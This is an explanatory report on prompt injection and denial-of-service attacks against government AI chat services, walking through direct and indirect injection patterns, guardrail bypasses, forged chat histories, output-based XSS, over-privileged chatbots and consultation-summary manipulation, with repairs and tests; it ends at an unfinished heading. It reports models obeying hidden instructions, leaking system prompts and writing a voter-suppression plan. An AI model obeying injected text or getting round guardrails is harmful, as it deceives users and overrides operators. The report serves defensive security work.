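# Prompt Injection and Denial of Service in Government AI Chat Services: Attacks, Testing Before Release and Repair

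## How a government chat service works and where it can be attacked

A government chat service uses a large language model to answer questions that people ask a public body in ordinary language. The model is a program that has learned the patterns of language from a vast body of text. It continues whatever text it receives, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The rest of the service includes a web page or app, server code, a search index, filters, and sometimes tools that let the model act in other computer systems.

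Prompt injection and denial of service both exploit the way these services work. In prompt injection, an attacker uses text to steer the model away from the operator's instructions. In denial of service, an attacker uses up the service's capacity or budget so that other people cannot use it. Neither attack requires breaking into a computer, and both can start in the box where citizens type their questions.

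Government chat services have recently moved from trials to general use. In May 2026 the UK government began opening its chatbot to everyone who uses the GOV.UK app, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The agency's guide *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) labels the chatbot experimental. The United States followed with America.gov on 29 September 2026. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) describes it as drawing on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees and deadlines.

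### From question to reply

Suppose a carer wants to know whether a part-time job will end her Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who look after someone with a disability. She signs in to the GOV.UK app and types her question. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, lists each part of the system that the question passes through. Engineers may have replaced some parts since, but the sequence is typical of a service that answers from an official website.

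The question first reaches the server code, which runs a quick check for fixed patterns, such as an email address or sixteen digits in a row, and rejects the question if it finds one. This keeps out personal data but does little to stop hostile questions, because no fixed pattern reliably separates an attack from an oddly worded question.

Next, the model sorts the question. It receives the carer's words and a set of possible response strategies and picks one, such as returning a greeting, handling a request for advice or looking up an answer. The service also has an input guardrail, which stops inappropriate questions before the service generates an answer. A guardrail is a separate check that blocks or changes what goes into the model or comes out of it. The question costs the operator money from the sorting step onwards, because cloud providers usually charge for every token that a model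 reads or writes. The sorting step can also be attacked, because the model is reading a stranger's text, and wording that misleads it when it answers may also mislead it when it sorts.

If the question is genuine, the service then retrieves relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. A separate embedding model converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the search index returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. DSIT said the index held about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages.

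Retrieval is the second place where text from outside the chat team enters the service. GOV.UK Chat retrieves pages written by government publishers, so an outsider would struggle to plant malicious text. But this protection depends almost entirely on who may publish. The website automatically sends each new or updated page to the index, and the filter that keeps out personal data checks only a document's metadata, such as its type, so it would not detect instructions to a model in the page's text.

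The server then assembles the model's input from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the retrieved passages and the carer's question. GOV.UK Chat's system prompt instructs the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens and writes a draft reply. Another model call checks the draft for tone, language, quality and any advice the service should not give. The carer sees nothing until the draft passes, and then gets a short answer with links to the pages it is based on.

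By this point, a single user message has triggered at least three language model calls, for sorting, answering and checking, and one embedding model call, all at no charge to the user.

The last part of the service is the log. DSIT keeps questions, answers and the individual model responses for twelve months, and the team has an administration system that highlights malicious use. A log is valuable evidence after an attack, but it also contains a large amount of text written by strangers. If a team later uses a model to summarise or grade the log, that model will also read any hostile text in it.

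### What the attacks are called

Someone in the carer's place could type an instruction that conflicts with the system prompt, such as telling the model to drop its restriction to official guidance. If the model complies, this is direct prompt injection, in which text typed by a user makes the model act against the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads for someone other than the attacker. America.gov offers an obvious way to do this because, as Oberoi explained, users can upload PDFs that agencies have sent them and ask questions about the contents. A fraudster could send a forged benefit letter containing instructions for the model, and the victim would upload it herself.

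Jailbreaking, in the narrow sense, means getting a model to produce material that its safety training taught it to refuse. It breaks the developer's rules, whereas prompt injection overrides the operator's. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as different techniques but notes that people often use the words as synonyms. DSIT defines jailbreaking more broadly, as any case in which a user gets GOV.UK Chat to produce output outside its intended use. That definition also covers most direct prompt injection, so an agency that reports a "jailbreaking" test may have tested either or both.

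Denial of service makes a service too slow or unavailable for its legitimate users. Denial of wallet runs up the operator's usage bill until the money or quota is gone. The same flood of questions can cause either one, depending on how the operator buys computing. If capacity is fixed, the extra questions form a queue and everybody waits. When capacity grows on demand, the service stays fast but the bill climbs, and if the operator has set a spending limit, the service stops when the bill reaches it.

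The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software weaknesses, provides the usual classification of these risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models gives prompt injection the code LLM01. Denial of service and denial of wallet both fall under LLM10, which OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines as letting users run a model excessively and without control. LLM10 also includes copying a model by harvesting its answers, a minor concern for an agency that rents its model from a supplier.

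OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications in August 2026. Security documents still commonly use the codes from the 2025 list, so the table gives positions in both lists. The 2026 order comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

| 2025 code | 2026 rank | Category | Meaning for a chat service |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input text makes the model behave in ways the operator did not intend |
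| LLM02 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Replies reveal personal or confidential data |
| LLM03 | 4 | Supply chain | A third party's model, data or software brings a flaw with it |
| LLM04 | 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with training or embedding data |
| LLM05 | 10 | Improper output handling | Server code uses the model's output without checking it |
| LLM06 | 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
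| LLM07 | 8 | System prompt leakage; in 2026, hidden context exposure | Users extract the system prompt or, in the wider 2026 version, tool descriptions and policies |
| LLM08 | 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search index let attackers plant or extract text |
| LLM09 | 7 | Misinformation | Replies are false but credible |
| LLM10 | 6 | Unbounded consumption | Users can trigger more model work than the operator can bear |

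The OWASP ranking reflects professional concern more than recorded harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make the new edition's top ten by incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far found little worth taking. What an attacker can gain depends heavily on what the service can do.

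### Services that answer and services that act

GOV.UK Chat restates published guidance. According to DSIT, it makes no decisions and takes no actions for its users. An attacker who injects instructions into such a service usually just gets a strange reply on their own screen. They can publish a screenshot to embarrass the department or use the model for free for their own purposes, but the service has no case files to steal or payments to redirect. To seriously harm other users, an attacker would have to target something those users share, for example by planting a passage in the index or causing an outage.

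Unlike public chat services, staff assistants serve officials whom the employer can identify, so an anonymous flood of questions is less likely. They also read far more sensitive material, much of it from outside government. In *Whitehall and AI*, Aiyar-Majeed and Gill surveyed the British tools of 2024, including Redbox, which summarised the documents in ministers' red boxes. Departments were also using AI to analyse ministerial correspondence and public complaints, and were testing a model that extracted themes from responses to public consultations. Some participants in the paper's discussions already worried that respondents would game such tools. Anyone can put text in front of the model without an account by answering a consultation or writing a letter of complaint, and the official who reads the summary may not see the passage that distorted it.

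The stakes rise again once the model has tools, meaning functions in other systems that the server code will run at the model's request: look up a case, send an email, change an address. An injected instruction can then have effects that nobody reads before they happen. This is the territory of excessive agency, which practitioners moved from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list. (GOV.UK Chat's sorting step also relies on what engineers call tool-calling, but there the model only chooses among ways of replying.)

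Government chat services are also moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. According to Oberoi, America.gov will handle forms, applications and renewals from 2027, and the Government Digital Service plans to experiment with agentic AI, systems in which the model carries out tasks in several steps. An injection flaw that causes only embarrassment in a service that answers questions could let an attacker tamper with someone's application once the service can process it, even if the model is unchanged.

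### What is particular to public bodies

A company's chatbot has most of the same parts and the same weaknesses. Some of the consequences differ when the operator is a government.

People take the replies as official. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that America.gov, in its first days, contradicted the president on subjects such as the 2020 election and then stopped answering certain political questions. A private chatbot's answers about that election would probably not have made international news. The carer also has reason to act on what a government app tells her about her allowance, and a wrong answer could cost her money. No official can catch the error first, because, as the UK Government (2025) acknowledged in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, people cannot review chatbot replies in real time. The playbook told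 departments to exercise human control at other stages instead, by testing fully before deployment and checking regularly afterwards. It also told them to label automated replies, but a labelled reply is still official.

Access is often anonymous because a person asking about debt, immigration or domestic violence may not want to give a name. America.gov asks for neither an account nor an identity. GOV.UK Chat users, however, sign in with GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared account system, and the service groups each person's interactions into a history, according to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*. Sign-in makes usage limits far easier to enforce, because the operator can count each account's requests and block the account if necessary, but some people will not ask their questions if they have to sign in.

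A public body also has to serve everyone. A shop that turns away customers whose messages look suspicious loses a few sales, but an agency that tightens its guardrails will block some claimants who write in broken English, paste in a long letter, or describe a crime because they were its victim, and they have no other agency to go to. Aiyar-Majeed and Gill argued that when a firm loses trust, another provider may take its place, whereas a loss of trust in government may harm the public more widely or make people sceptical of using AI for that function at all.

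Denial of wallet also affects a ministry differently from a start-up. The start-up could face the financial ruin that OWASP warns of. The ministry will not go bankrupt, but it usually has a budget fixed for the year, and its chat service brings in no revenue that rises with use. If an attacker uses up that budget by the autumn, the agency must take money from something else or switch the service off, in which case the carer loses access just as in a direct denial-of-service attack, only later.

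Finally, governments often share one AI platform across many agencies. The US General Services Administration (GSA) offers federal agencies a free platform, USAi, for chat, code generation and document summaries. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the site's promise to turn "29,000 websites into one", and *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that the president has ordered agencies to integrate many of their services with it. Sharing a platform lets one competent team repair a flaw for every agency at once, but every agency has the flaw until that team repairs it. An outage also affects every agency that sends the public to the shared site. Where agencies use a platform for free, the office that receives the bill may not be the one whose users are increasing it.

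## Prompt injection: how a model comes to follow an attacker's text

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the operator's rules, the documents and the user's words as one sequence of tokens. If a stranger adds a few sentences, the model receives them in the same sequence as the rules.

### One sequence of tokens

*PromptShield* (2025), a paper on detecting injections, writes this arrangement as a formula. The application appends the data d directly to the operator's instruction p to form the string p‖d, and the model returns F(p‖d). In the paper's example, p tells the model to summarise the passage that follows, d is the opening of the US Declaration of Independence, and the model returns a summary. F takes only one argument, so if d also contains a command, the model receives one text with two commands and has no fixed rule for choosing between them.

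The model calculates, from that text and the reply so far, how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Training has made the model likely to continue a command with text that carries it out, which is why both the operator's command and a command in a retrieved page affect the reply.

Chat systems put markers around each part of the input to show where it came from, and developers train their models to favour the operator's part. But the markers are also tokens, and training only strengthens the model's tendency to favour the operator. This tendency holds most of the time, and attackers look for wording that makes it fail.

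### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have dealt with a similar confusion for nearly 30 years. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a web form asks for a surname, and careless server code pastes whatever the visitor types into a command that looks up that surname. A visitor can type a punctuation mark that ends the surname, then add a command of their own, such as one that lists every record. The database runs the added command because the code sent the visitor's text and its own command as one string.

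A parameterised query prevents this. The developer sends the database a command with a gap in it, and passes the visitor's text as a separate argument. The database fixes the structure of the command separately from the text, then fills the gap with the text as a value. Whatever the text contains, the database can only search for it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C argued that it is dangerous to expect, as many web developers do, that prompt injection has a cure similar to the one for SQL injection. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the government and the public on cyber security. The argument is that a database treats instructions and data differently, executing the first and storing or comparing the second, so a parameterised query can keep them separate. A language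 model has no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token, whoever wrote the tokens before it. Developers can train a model to prefer the operator's instructions, mark which text is data, or scan for attacks. These measures make a successful attack less likely but do not rule it out.

David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but if it will always be confusable, they have to limit what it can do. David C adds that a language model may not be a good choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

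Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, a proposed security framework for government chatbots, compares prompt injection to SQL injection before parameterised queries existed, but notes that instructions and data can't be cleanly separated in a prompt. David C agrees about the technology but not that the comparison helps. He worries that a team that thinks of SQL will buy a filter and assume the problem is solved.

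The NCSC argument concerns current models and is not a proof, since David C says only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. It also does not cover how often attacks work. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the flaw remains, but the danger depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone typing into an anonymous chat box can try all day, while someone who sends a single letter to a ministry gets one attempt and may never learn whether it worked. David C recommends logging failed tool calls partly because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it succeeds.

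### Patterns of direct injection

The simplest direct attack adds another task to the input. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the naive attack and distinguishes it from context ignoring, in which the attacker also tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, describes a subtler variant in which the attacker writes a fake reply to the operator's task and then adds a new task. Because the model continues whatever text it receives, a task that already looks finished has less influence on what it writes next.

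Other attackers assign the model a role. They describe a character without restrictions, or claim that the conversation is in a special developer mode, and ask for the answer that would fit. The system prompt is still in the input, but the attacker's story makes breaking its rules the natural continuation. According to Patil, the security company HiddenLayer instead wrote its requests to look like a policy configuration file and found that a single prompt of this kind worked on all the major model families it tried.

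Disguising a request works mainly against the guardrails. An attacker can encode the request, write it in another language or put blank characters between the letters. Patil says the blank characters were enough to get past PromptGuard, a filter made by Meta. A guardrail is often a much smaller model than the one it protects, so it may fail to recognise text that the larger model can interpret. Lists of forbidden phrases do even worse, because an attacker can reword a command in more ways than a list can cover.

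An attacker can also spread a request over several turns. A chat service normally sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message, so anything the attacker has established stays in the input. Patil lists eight families of these attacks. In one, the attacker starts with harmless questions and escalates in small steps, referring to the model's own replies. In another, the attacker splits a request into pieces that look innocent separately. A guardrail that checks one message at a time will miss both. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*, reported that a prolonged exchange led Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model to write an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. That was jailbreaking in the narrow sense, as is most of what researchers have measured over several turns. Models get less safety training on an operator's rules,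 such as keeping to official guidance, than on a developer's ban on election manipulation, so there is little reason to expect the operator's rules to hold up better.

### Text that arrives in a document

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the malicious instructions come from text the model retrieves. Early work had assumed that the person typing was the attacker. The researchers tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, through a browser sidebar that let the model read whichever page the user had open. They put instructions in the page's HTML comments, which a browser does not display. When a user then asked an ordinary question, the chatbot followed the hidden instructions. In one session it drew out the user's name through small talk and offered a disguised link.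 In others it gave false summaries of search results.

In those tests, a filter blocked certain hostile prompts typed into the chat box but did not check text from web pages, so the same prompts got through that way. The injected instructions usually stayed in force for the rest of the conversation, so one malicious page could affect answers to later questions.

Greshake and colleagues sorted injections by how they are delivered, and their categories fit government services well. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves text where a search will find it. In active delivery, the attacker sends it, for instance in an email that an assistant will process. In user-driven delivery, the attacker tricks the victim into entering the text, which is how the forged benefit letter would reach America.gov. With any of these methods, the attacker can also hide the text by encoding it or placing it in an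 image. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) still applies these categories, in its case to product documents that a model turns into compliance reports.

Passive delivery takes little text. Patil cites an experiment in which five malicious documents in a collection of a million were enough for attacks to succeed up to 90% of the time on commercial models. The size of the collection gives little protection because retrieval picks the passages closest in meaning to the question, so the attacker's text only has to match more closely than the other passages on that topic. But someone still has to get the documents into the collection, which on GOV.UK requires publishing rights.

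Active delivery is harder to prevent because many public bodies exist partly to receive documents from strangers. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of a CV containing instructions in white text on a white background, which the model reads but the recruiter does not see. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that a grant application is well suited to this attack because the applicant controls every word and wants a particular result.

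How well this works depends heavily on the model. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested how models review scientific papers that have instructions to the reviewing model inserted in them. Most models clearly shifted their ratings in the intended direction, but a few, including one version of Llama 3.1, barely changed theirs. An agency therefore cannot assume that a result for one model applies to the next one it adopts.

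For several years, nearly all the evidence came from laboratories. To find real cases, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a co-author (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines for phrases typical of injections. They confirmed 15,387 injections, most of them copies of a few dozen templates. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not show. In the general web sample, they found injections on about eight pages in every million.

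Most of the people responsible were not criminals. In the general web sample, site operators had put about four-fifths of the injections on their own pages. Only 220 of the 12,075 injections in that sample came from ordinary users, in comments and posts. Common aims across the whole collection included protecting content from AI systems and identifying bots. Some injections had more obvious victims. One template, repeated more than 1,200 times on a single site, told the model to send its user to a different website.

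Khodayari and colleagues also found that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task directly, and 43% added jailbreak language. The 99% figure partly reflects the search method, since the team searched for phrases such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The search would have missed an injection phrased as a polite note to the reader, so the total number of injections found is probably too low as well.

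The team then ran 5,200 trials on 13 models to see whether these injections worked. Smaller models followed up to 8% of them when they received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, such as its headings and tags, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Presumably this structure, which a letter pasted into a text box lacks, helps a model distinguish a stray comment from the article around it.

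### One consultation response among hundreds

Suppose a ministry consults the public on closing some rural bus routes and receives 600 responses. An official gives them to an AI assistant for staff and asks for the main arguments and the balance of opinion. One respondent, who wants the closures to go ahead, has written two ordinary paragraphs and then a passage telling the model to report broad support and leave out any argument about reaching hospital appointments.

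If the assistant puts everything into a single input, the model receives the official's request followed by 600 responses, one of which contains a competing request. If the attack succeeds, the official gets a summary that reads as fluently as an accurate one but leaves out an argument. The official could notice the omission only by reading the responses, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

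The closest experiment is by Gudiño-Rosero, who used opinions from a British deliberation exercise in which groups of about five people answered policy questions. Seven small models each wrote a statement of the group's consensus. Gudiño-Rosero then replaced one person's opinion with an injected text, ran the models again and recorded whether the consensus changed between agreement, disagreement and ambiguity. When the injected text supported the proposal, 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of disagreeing statements switched to agreement. Attacks against proposals worked less often but still turned 35.3% of agreeing statements into disagreement.

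These rates overstate the effect of the injected commands, because replacing one opinion out of five can legitimately change the balance of a divided group, and the experiment did not test an ordinary opinion in place of the injected text. But direct orders to the model and texts insisting that agreement was impossible changed the result more often than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. If the models had only been counting one more opinion on that side, the style of the text should not have mattered so much.

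The bus consultation also has 600 responses instead of five, and the ministry would probably use a stronger model, which should make it harder to reverse the overall balance. Removing one argument that only a few people made is a much smaller change, and a summary omits minor points anyway.

The British government has built a dedicated tool for this work called Consult. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an official description, puts the cost of the existing manual method at up to £100,000 per consultation. According to DSIT's transparency record of May 2025, Consult inserts the responses into prompt templates, in batches where necessary, and sends them to a model in a series of steps. The design changes what an injected passage can do:

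- **Judging agreement:** The model labels each response separately as for or against the proposal. An injection here can change only the label on the attacker's own response, which the attacker could have done by writing a different opinion.
- **Finding themes:** The model reads a batch of responses together and lists their themes. Here the bus passage could remove the hospital argument from the list for that batch. If people in other batches raised it too, it would still reach the final list.
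- **Combining themes:** The model merges the lists from all the batches. It no longer receives the original responses, so the attacker's text has an effect only if some of it survived in the name of a theme.
- **Matching responses to themes:** The model assigns every response to the agreed themes. A theme that the attacker invented would probably match very few responses and look unimportant.

The software also checks the format of each output, but a false list of themes can pass that check. On this reading of the design, Consult would be fairly good at resisting attempts to fake a majority, but weaker against attempts to suppress a rare argument. DSIT's record lists bias, opaque models, specialist language and legal concerns among the tool's risks, but does not mention prompt injection.

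*Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, describes two human checks. Policy staff approve the list of themes, and reviewers compare individual responses with the themes assigned to them. In a trial on a live consultation about disability benefits, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers, spending a median of 19 seconds on each. That is long enough to notice a paragraph addressed to an AI system, if a reviewer opens that response and the text is visible.

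The damage in everybody else's responses is harder to detect. Reviewers in the trial marked 4.5% of answers as fitting none of the listed themes. The Incubator for AI reasonably took this as a sign that no common theme was missing, but a few complaints about hospital appointments would go unnoticed within that 4.5%.

Members of the public identified this risk without technical training. Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked 144 people to discuss Consult in small groups for its *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025). More than three-quarters were still concerned that someone could deliberately manipulate the model after hearing the developers' plans to address this, though more participants thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks than thought the opposite. The developers replied that human oversight would remain and that they were working with academics on a thorough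 red-teaming exercise, in which testers play the attacker.

### What an attacker gains from a service that only answers

The most visible thing an attacker can gain from a public chatbot that looks up guidance is a false statement under the government's name, such as an invented benefit or an insult to a minister. An attacker could forge a screenshot of such a statement in a few minutes, but with injection a journalist may be able to repeat the attack and confirm that the service produced the words.

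The attacker may also obtain the system prompt. Greshake and colleagues recount that researchers were extracting hidden instructions from applications before anyone had named indirect injection. The prompt shows an attacker which rules to work around, although a model can also invent a convincing one. A sensible team writes these instructions on the assumption that they will become public, and so leaves out passwords, which would make a leak serious.

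People can also get a benefits chatbot to write their essays or computer code at the taxpayer's expense. One person's use costs little, and the bill becomes a problem only when many people do this or somebody automates it. For comparison, Consult's developers told Nesta that the tokens for analysing a whole recent consultation cost less than £240.

When the attacker is the only person who sees the reply, prompt injection in such a service is mostly just an embarrassment, as long as the software around the model treats its output as untrusted. But embarrassment can still end a service. 404 Media's *Swedish Prime Minister Pulls AI Campaign Tool* describes a website on which the prime minister's party let visitors generate a video of him holding up a name of their choice. The party shut the site down after visitors entered the names of Hitler and the mass murderer Anders Breivik. The site had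 no chatbot to inject, and the party lost little because it was only a campaign gimmick. If a department withdrew a benefits service for the same reason, every claimant who relied on it would lose it.

The view fails once a false answer reaches someone who acts on it. Patil cites two cases. New York City's MyCity chatbot told businesses to do things that would have broken housing and employment law, and Air Canada was held legally responsible for wrong advice its chatbot gave a customer. Neither case involved an attacker, but they show the harm that official-looking errors can do. Indirect injection lets an attacker choose the error and the victim. If the carer uploads a forged letter, and the reply tells her to confirm her bank details at a certain address, she may do it because she trusts the source, without the service itself taking any action.

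A distorted consultation summary can do harm in a similar way, since the model only writes text and officials act on it. English courts expect a public body to consider consultation responses conscientiously before it decides. The Consultation Institute, which advises public bodies on running consultations, warns that if an AI system analyses the responses on its own and misses an argument that required a reply, the consultation will be unlawful. The outcome may be less certain, because courts look at the circumstances of each case. But the legal risk also gives opponents of the bus closures a motive to attack the system. One of them could plant the passage that hides the hospital argument, wait for the ministry to overlook that argument, and then challenge the decision in court.

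## Flaws around the model that make an injection serious

The harm an injection does depends on what the rest of the service does with the model's output. The output is only text, but it becomes dangerous when server code runs it as a database query, a browser runs it as a script, or it carries private data to an address the attacker controls. Microsoft (2025) therefore counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaking a user's data or taking an action the user did not intend.

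Most of the flaws that allow this are familiar from ordinary web security. In 2025 the security company Pen Test Partners found four related weaknesses in the website chatbot of Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and the Continent. Eurostar is not a government agency, but its chatbot was in live public use and the testers' account is unusually detailed. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes the account at length.

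### Checks that an attacker can skip

A chat service has to store the earlier conversation because the model receives it again with each new message. Eurostar's service stored it in the visitor's browser, which sent the whole history back to the server with each message. A guardrail checked new messages, and a cryptographic signature showed that a message had passed. The signature is calculated from the message and a secret key, so a visitor who changes the message cannot produce a matching one.

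The signatures could have worked, but the server verified only the one on the latest message. Ross Donald, who ran the test, put an injection in an earlier message and sent a harmless new one that passed the guardrail. The server accepted the new message's signature and passed the entire history to the model, including the injection, which no guardrail had checked. The model then revealed its name and system prompt. Pen Test Partners counted the guardrail bypass and this disclosure as two separate flaws.

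Forged history also makes an injection more effective, because the attacker can write messages in the operator's name. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 ready-made chatbot plugins installed on more than 10,000 websites, including some local government sites. Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, accepted whatever history the browser sent. In a test on 300 live chatbots that used the most common plugin, a plain request extracted the system prompt from 1% of them, and a forged operator message extracted it from 56%.

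Drupal's *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message* reports a similar gap in two guardrails for Drupal, a publishing system that many public bodies use. Databricks documents that its AI gateway also evaluates only the most recent message. Checking only the latest message is less dangerous if the server stores the history, because the server can check each message when it arrives.

The simplest repair is to keep the conversation on the server and accept only the new message from the browser. Kaya and colleagues suggest signing each message as an alternative. The server then has to verify every signature, and each signature should also cover the message's author, position and conversation. Otherwise an attacker could copy a genuine message from one chat into another.

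To confirm the repair, a tester captures an ordinary request, changes one word in an earlier message and resends the request. The server should either reject the request or use its own copy of the message, and the log of the model's input will show which it did. The tester then tries deleting a message, reordering the messages and adding a forged operator message.

Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the plugin makers in October 2024. The maker of the most common plugin moved message handling to its servers by December. Another maker said some of its features depend on modifying messages, and only added a warning to the log.

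### Replies that the browser treats as code

Eurostar's chatbot had instructions to write its replies in HTML, the language of web pages, so that they could link to help articles. The chat window inserted this HTML into the page without removing anything dangerous. Once Donald could inject instructions, he could easily make the model return arbitrary HTML, which can contain scripts for the browser to run. This kind of attack is called cross-site scripting (XSS).

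Donald tried only harmless examples. Pen Test Partners classed the flaw as self-XSS, meaning that the script runs in the attacker's own browser, so the attacker gains little. The danger grows when an injection reaches someone else's browser, for example through a forged letter that the victim uploads. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) describes how prompt injection and XSS in Lenovo's customer service chatbot let attackers steal session cookies. A website uses these cookies to recognise a signed-in user, so a thief may be able to act as that user. Lenovo has patched the flaw.

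Staff tools need the same protection. When an official opens a hostile conversation in a log viewer, the attacker's text appears in a browser signed in to an internal system. In a commissioned test, the security company Quarkslab gained administrator access by combining prompt injection and the display of formatted replies with ordinary web flaws.

The repair is to treat the model's reply as untrusted text. The page converts characters that have a special meaning in HTML, so the browser displays a script as text instead of running it. The page then allows only a few kinds of formatting and only links to approved addresses. A content security policy, which is a set of rules that the website sends to the browser, adds a second barrier by listing which scripts may run and where the page may load images and other content from.

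To check the repair, a tester can temporarily replace the model with a few lines of code that always return the same hostile reply, such as a script that would turn the page red. This saves the tester from having to persuade the model to write an attack. If the repair works, the page stays its normal colour. The tester repeats the check on every screen that displays replies, and with every way of writing a link or an image that the page supports.

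### Conversation identifiers that work for anyone

Eurostar's service gave each conversation and message a UUID, a long identifier that is hard to guess. But the server did not properly verify these identifiers and accepted simple strings in their place. Donald thought this could allow a more serious attack, in which one user's script would be replayed in another user's chat. Pen Test Partners did not test the full attack, so it has not been shown to work.

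The server should create each identifier itself, record which user or session it belongs to, and check on every request that the identifier belongs to the user or session making the request. Checking only the format would not stop someone from using a stolen identifier, because it has the right format. A service without accounts can tie identifiers to a random session cookie.

The test requires two sessions. The tester starts a conversation in one, copies the conversation's identifier into requests from the other, and tries to read, continue and delete the conversation. These attempts should all fail, as should attempts with invented or expired identifiers.

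### How Eurostar handled the report

The test exposed the model's name and the system prompt, but no other customer's data. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports that Eurostar said customer data was never at risk. Donald was more concerned about what would happen if Eurostar later gave the chatbot access to personal data or account details, which a government service would need to process applications.

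Eurostar had not commissioned the test (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but it had published a programme for reporting vulnerabilities. Donald submitted a report in June 2025 and received no answer for weeks, despite following up. When a colleague contacted Eurostar through LinkedIn, Eurostar said it had no record of the report. It had since outsourced the programme and launched a new reporting form, and Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost in the switch. At one point Eurostar suggested that the testers were attempting blackmail, although they had made no threat.

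Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December 2025, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners had confirmed the repairs before publishing, but also quotes Donald as not knowing how Eurostar had fixed the flaws or whether all of them were fully fixed. Pen Test Partners may have confirmed only that its original attacks no longer worked. An outside tester can check this, but only someone with access to the server code can tell whether the cause is gone.

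### Access wider than the task needs

Sometimes an attacker does not need an injection. Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes a new chatbot that the company's routine scans found on a client's network. The chatbot was still in development, but anyone on the internet could open the site, which automatically signed them in as an administrator and let them read the chat history.

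The tester spent an hour on prompt injection, and every attempt failed. But the chatbot freely explained that it turned users' requests into SQL queries, which other agents ran on a database, and it listed the tables they could read. It refused to run system commands or reveal the server's settings. When the tester asked for everything in a customer table, the chatbot said the table was too large and offered the first 100 rows. The tester accepted and received real, highly sensitive customer data. The client took the site offline the same day.

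The chatbot was doing what its developers had built it to do, so a better guardrail against injection would not have helped. The repair is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access it needs. A chatbot in development needs only invented records, and one that answers general questions doesn't need access to a customer table.

Some services do need personal data. Suppose a benefits service lets the carer from the first example ask when her next payment is due. If the model supplies the claimant's number to the payment tool, an injection could make it supply someone else's. The server code should instead take the number from her sign-in and give the model no way to change it.

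The same applies to tools that take actions. Kaya and colleagues built a simulated chatbot with a tool that notifies staff when a visitor mentions certain topics. The instructions to the model named the channel for these notifications, but the tool accepted any channel. They tried to make the model send a link of their choice to a channel visible to the whole organisation. Ordinary visitor messages succeeded in 37% to 38% of trials, averaged over 11 models, and a stricter system prompt made no difference. Stricter instructions for the tools reduced the success rates of attacks by 40% to 75%. Server code that accepts only the approved channel and topics would block this attack however the model responded.

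Some actions, such as sending an email, have to remain flexible. For these, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. Copilot can draft a message in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. The server must enforce that approval, because an injection can override an instruction telling the model to ask first.

To confirm these limits, a tester bypasses the model and uses its access directly to make requests that should all fail. The tester signs in to the database with the chatbot's credentials and tries to read a forbidden table, then calls each tool with another person's number, an unapproved channel or no user approval.

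### EchoLeak: from an incoming email to a data leak

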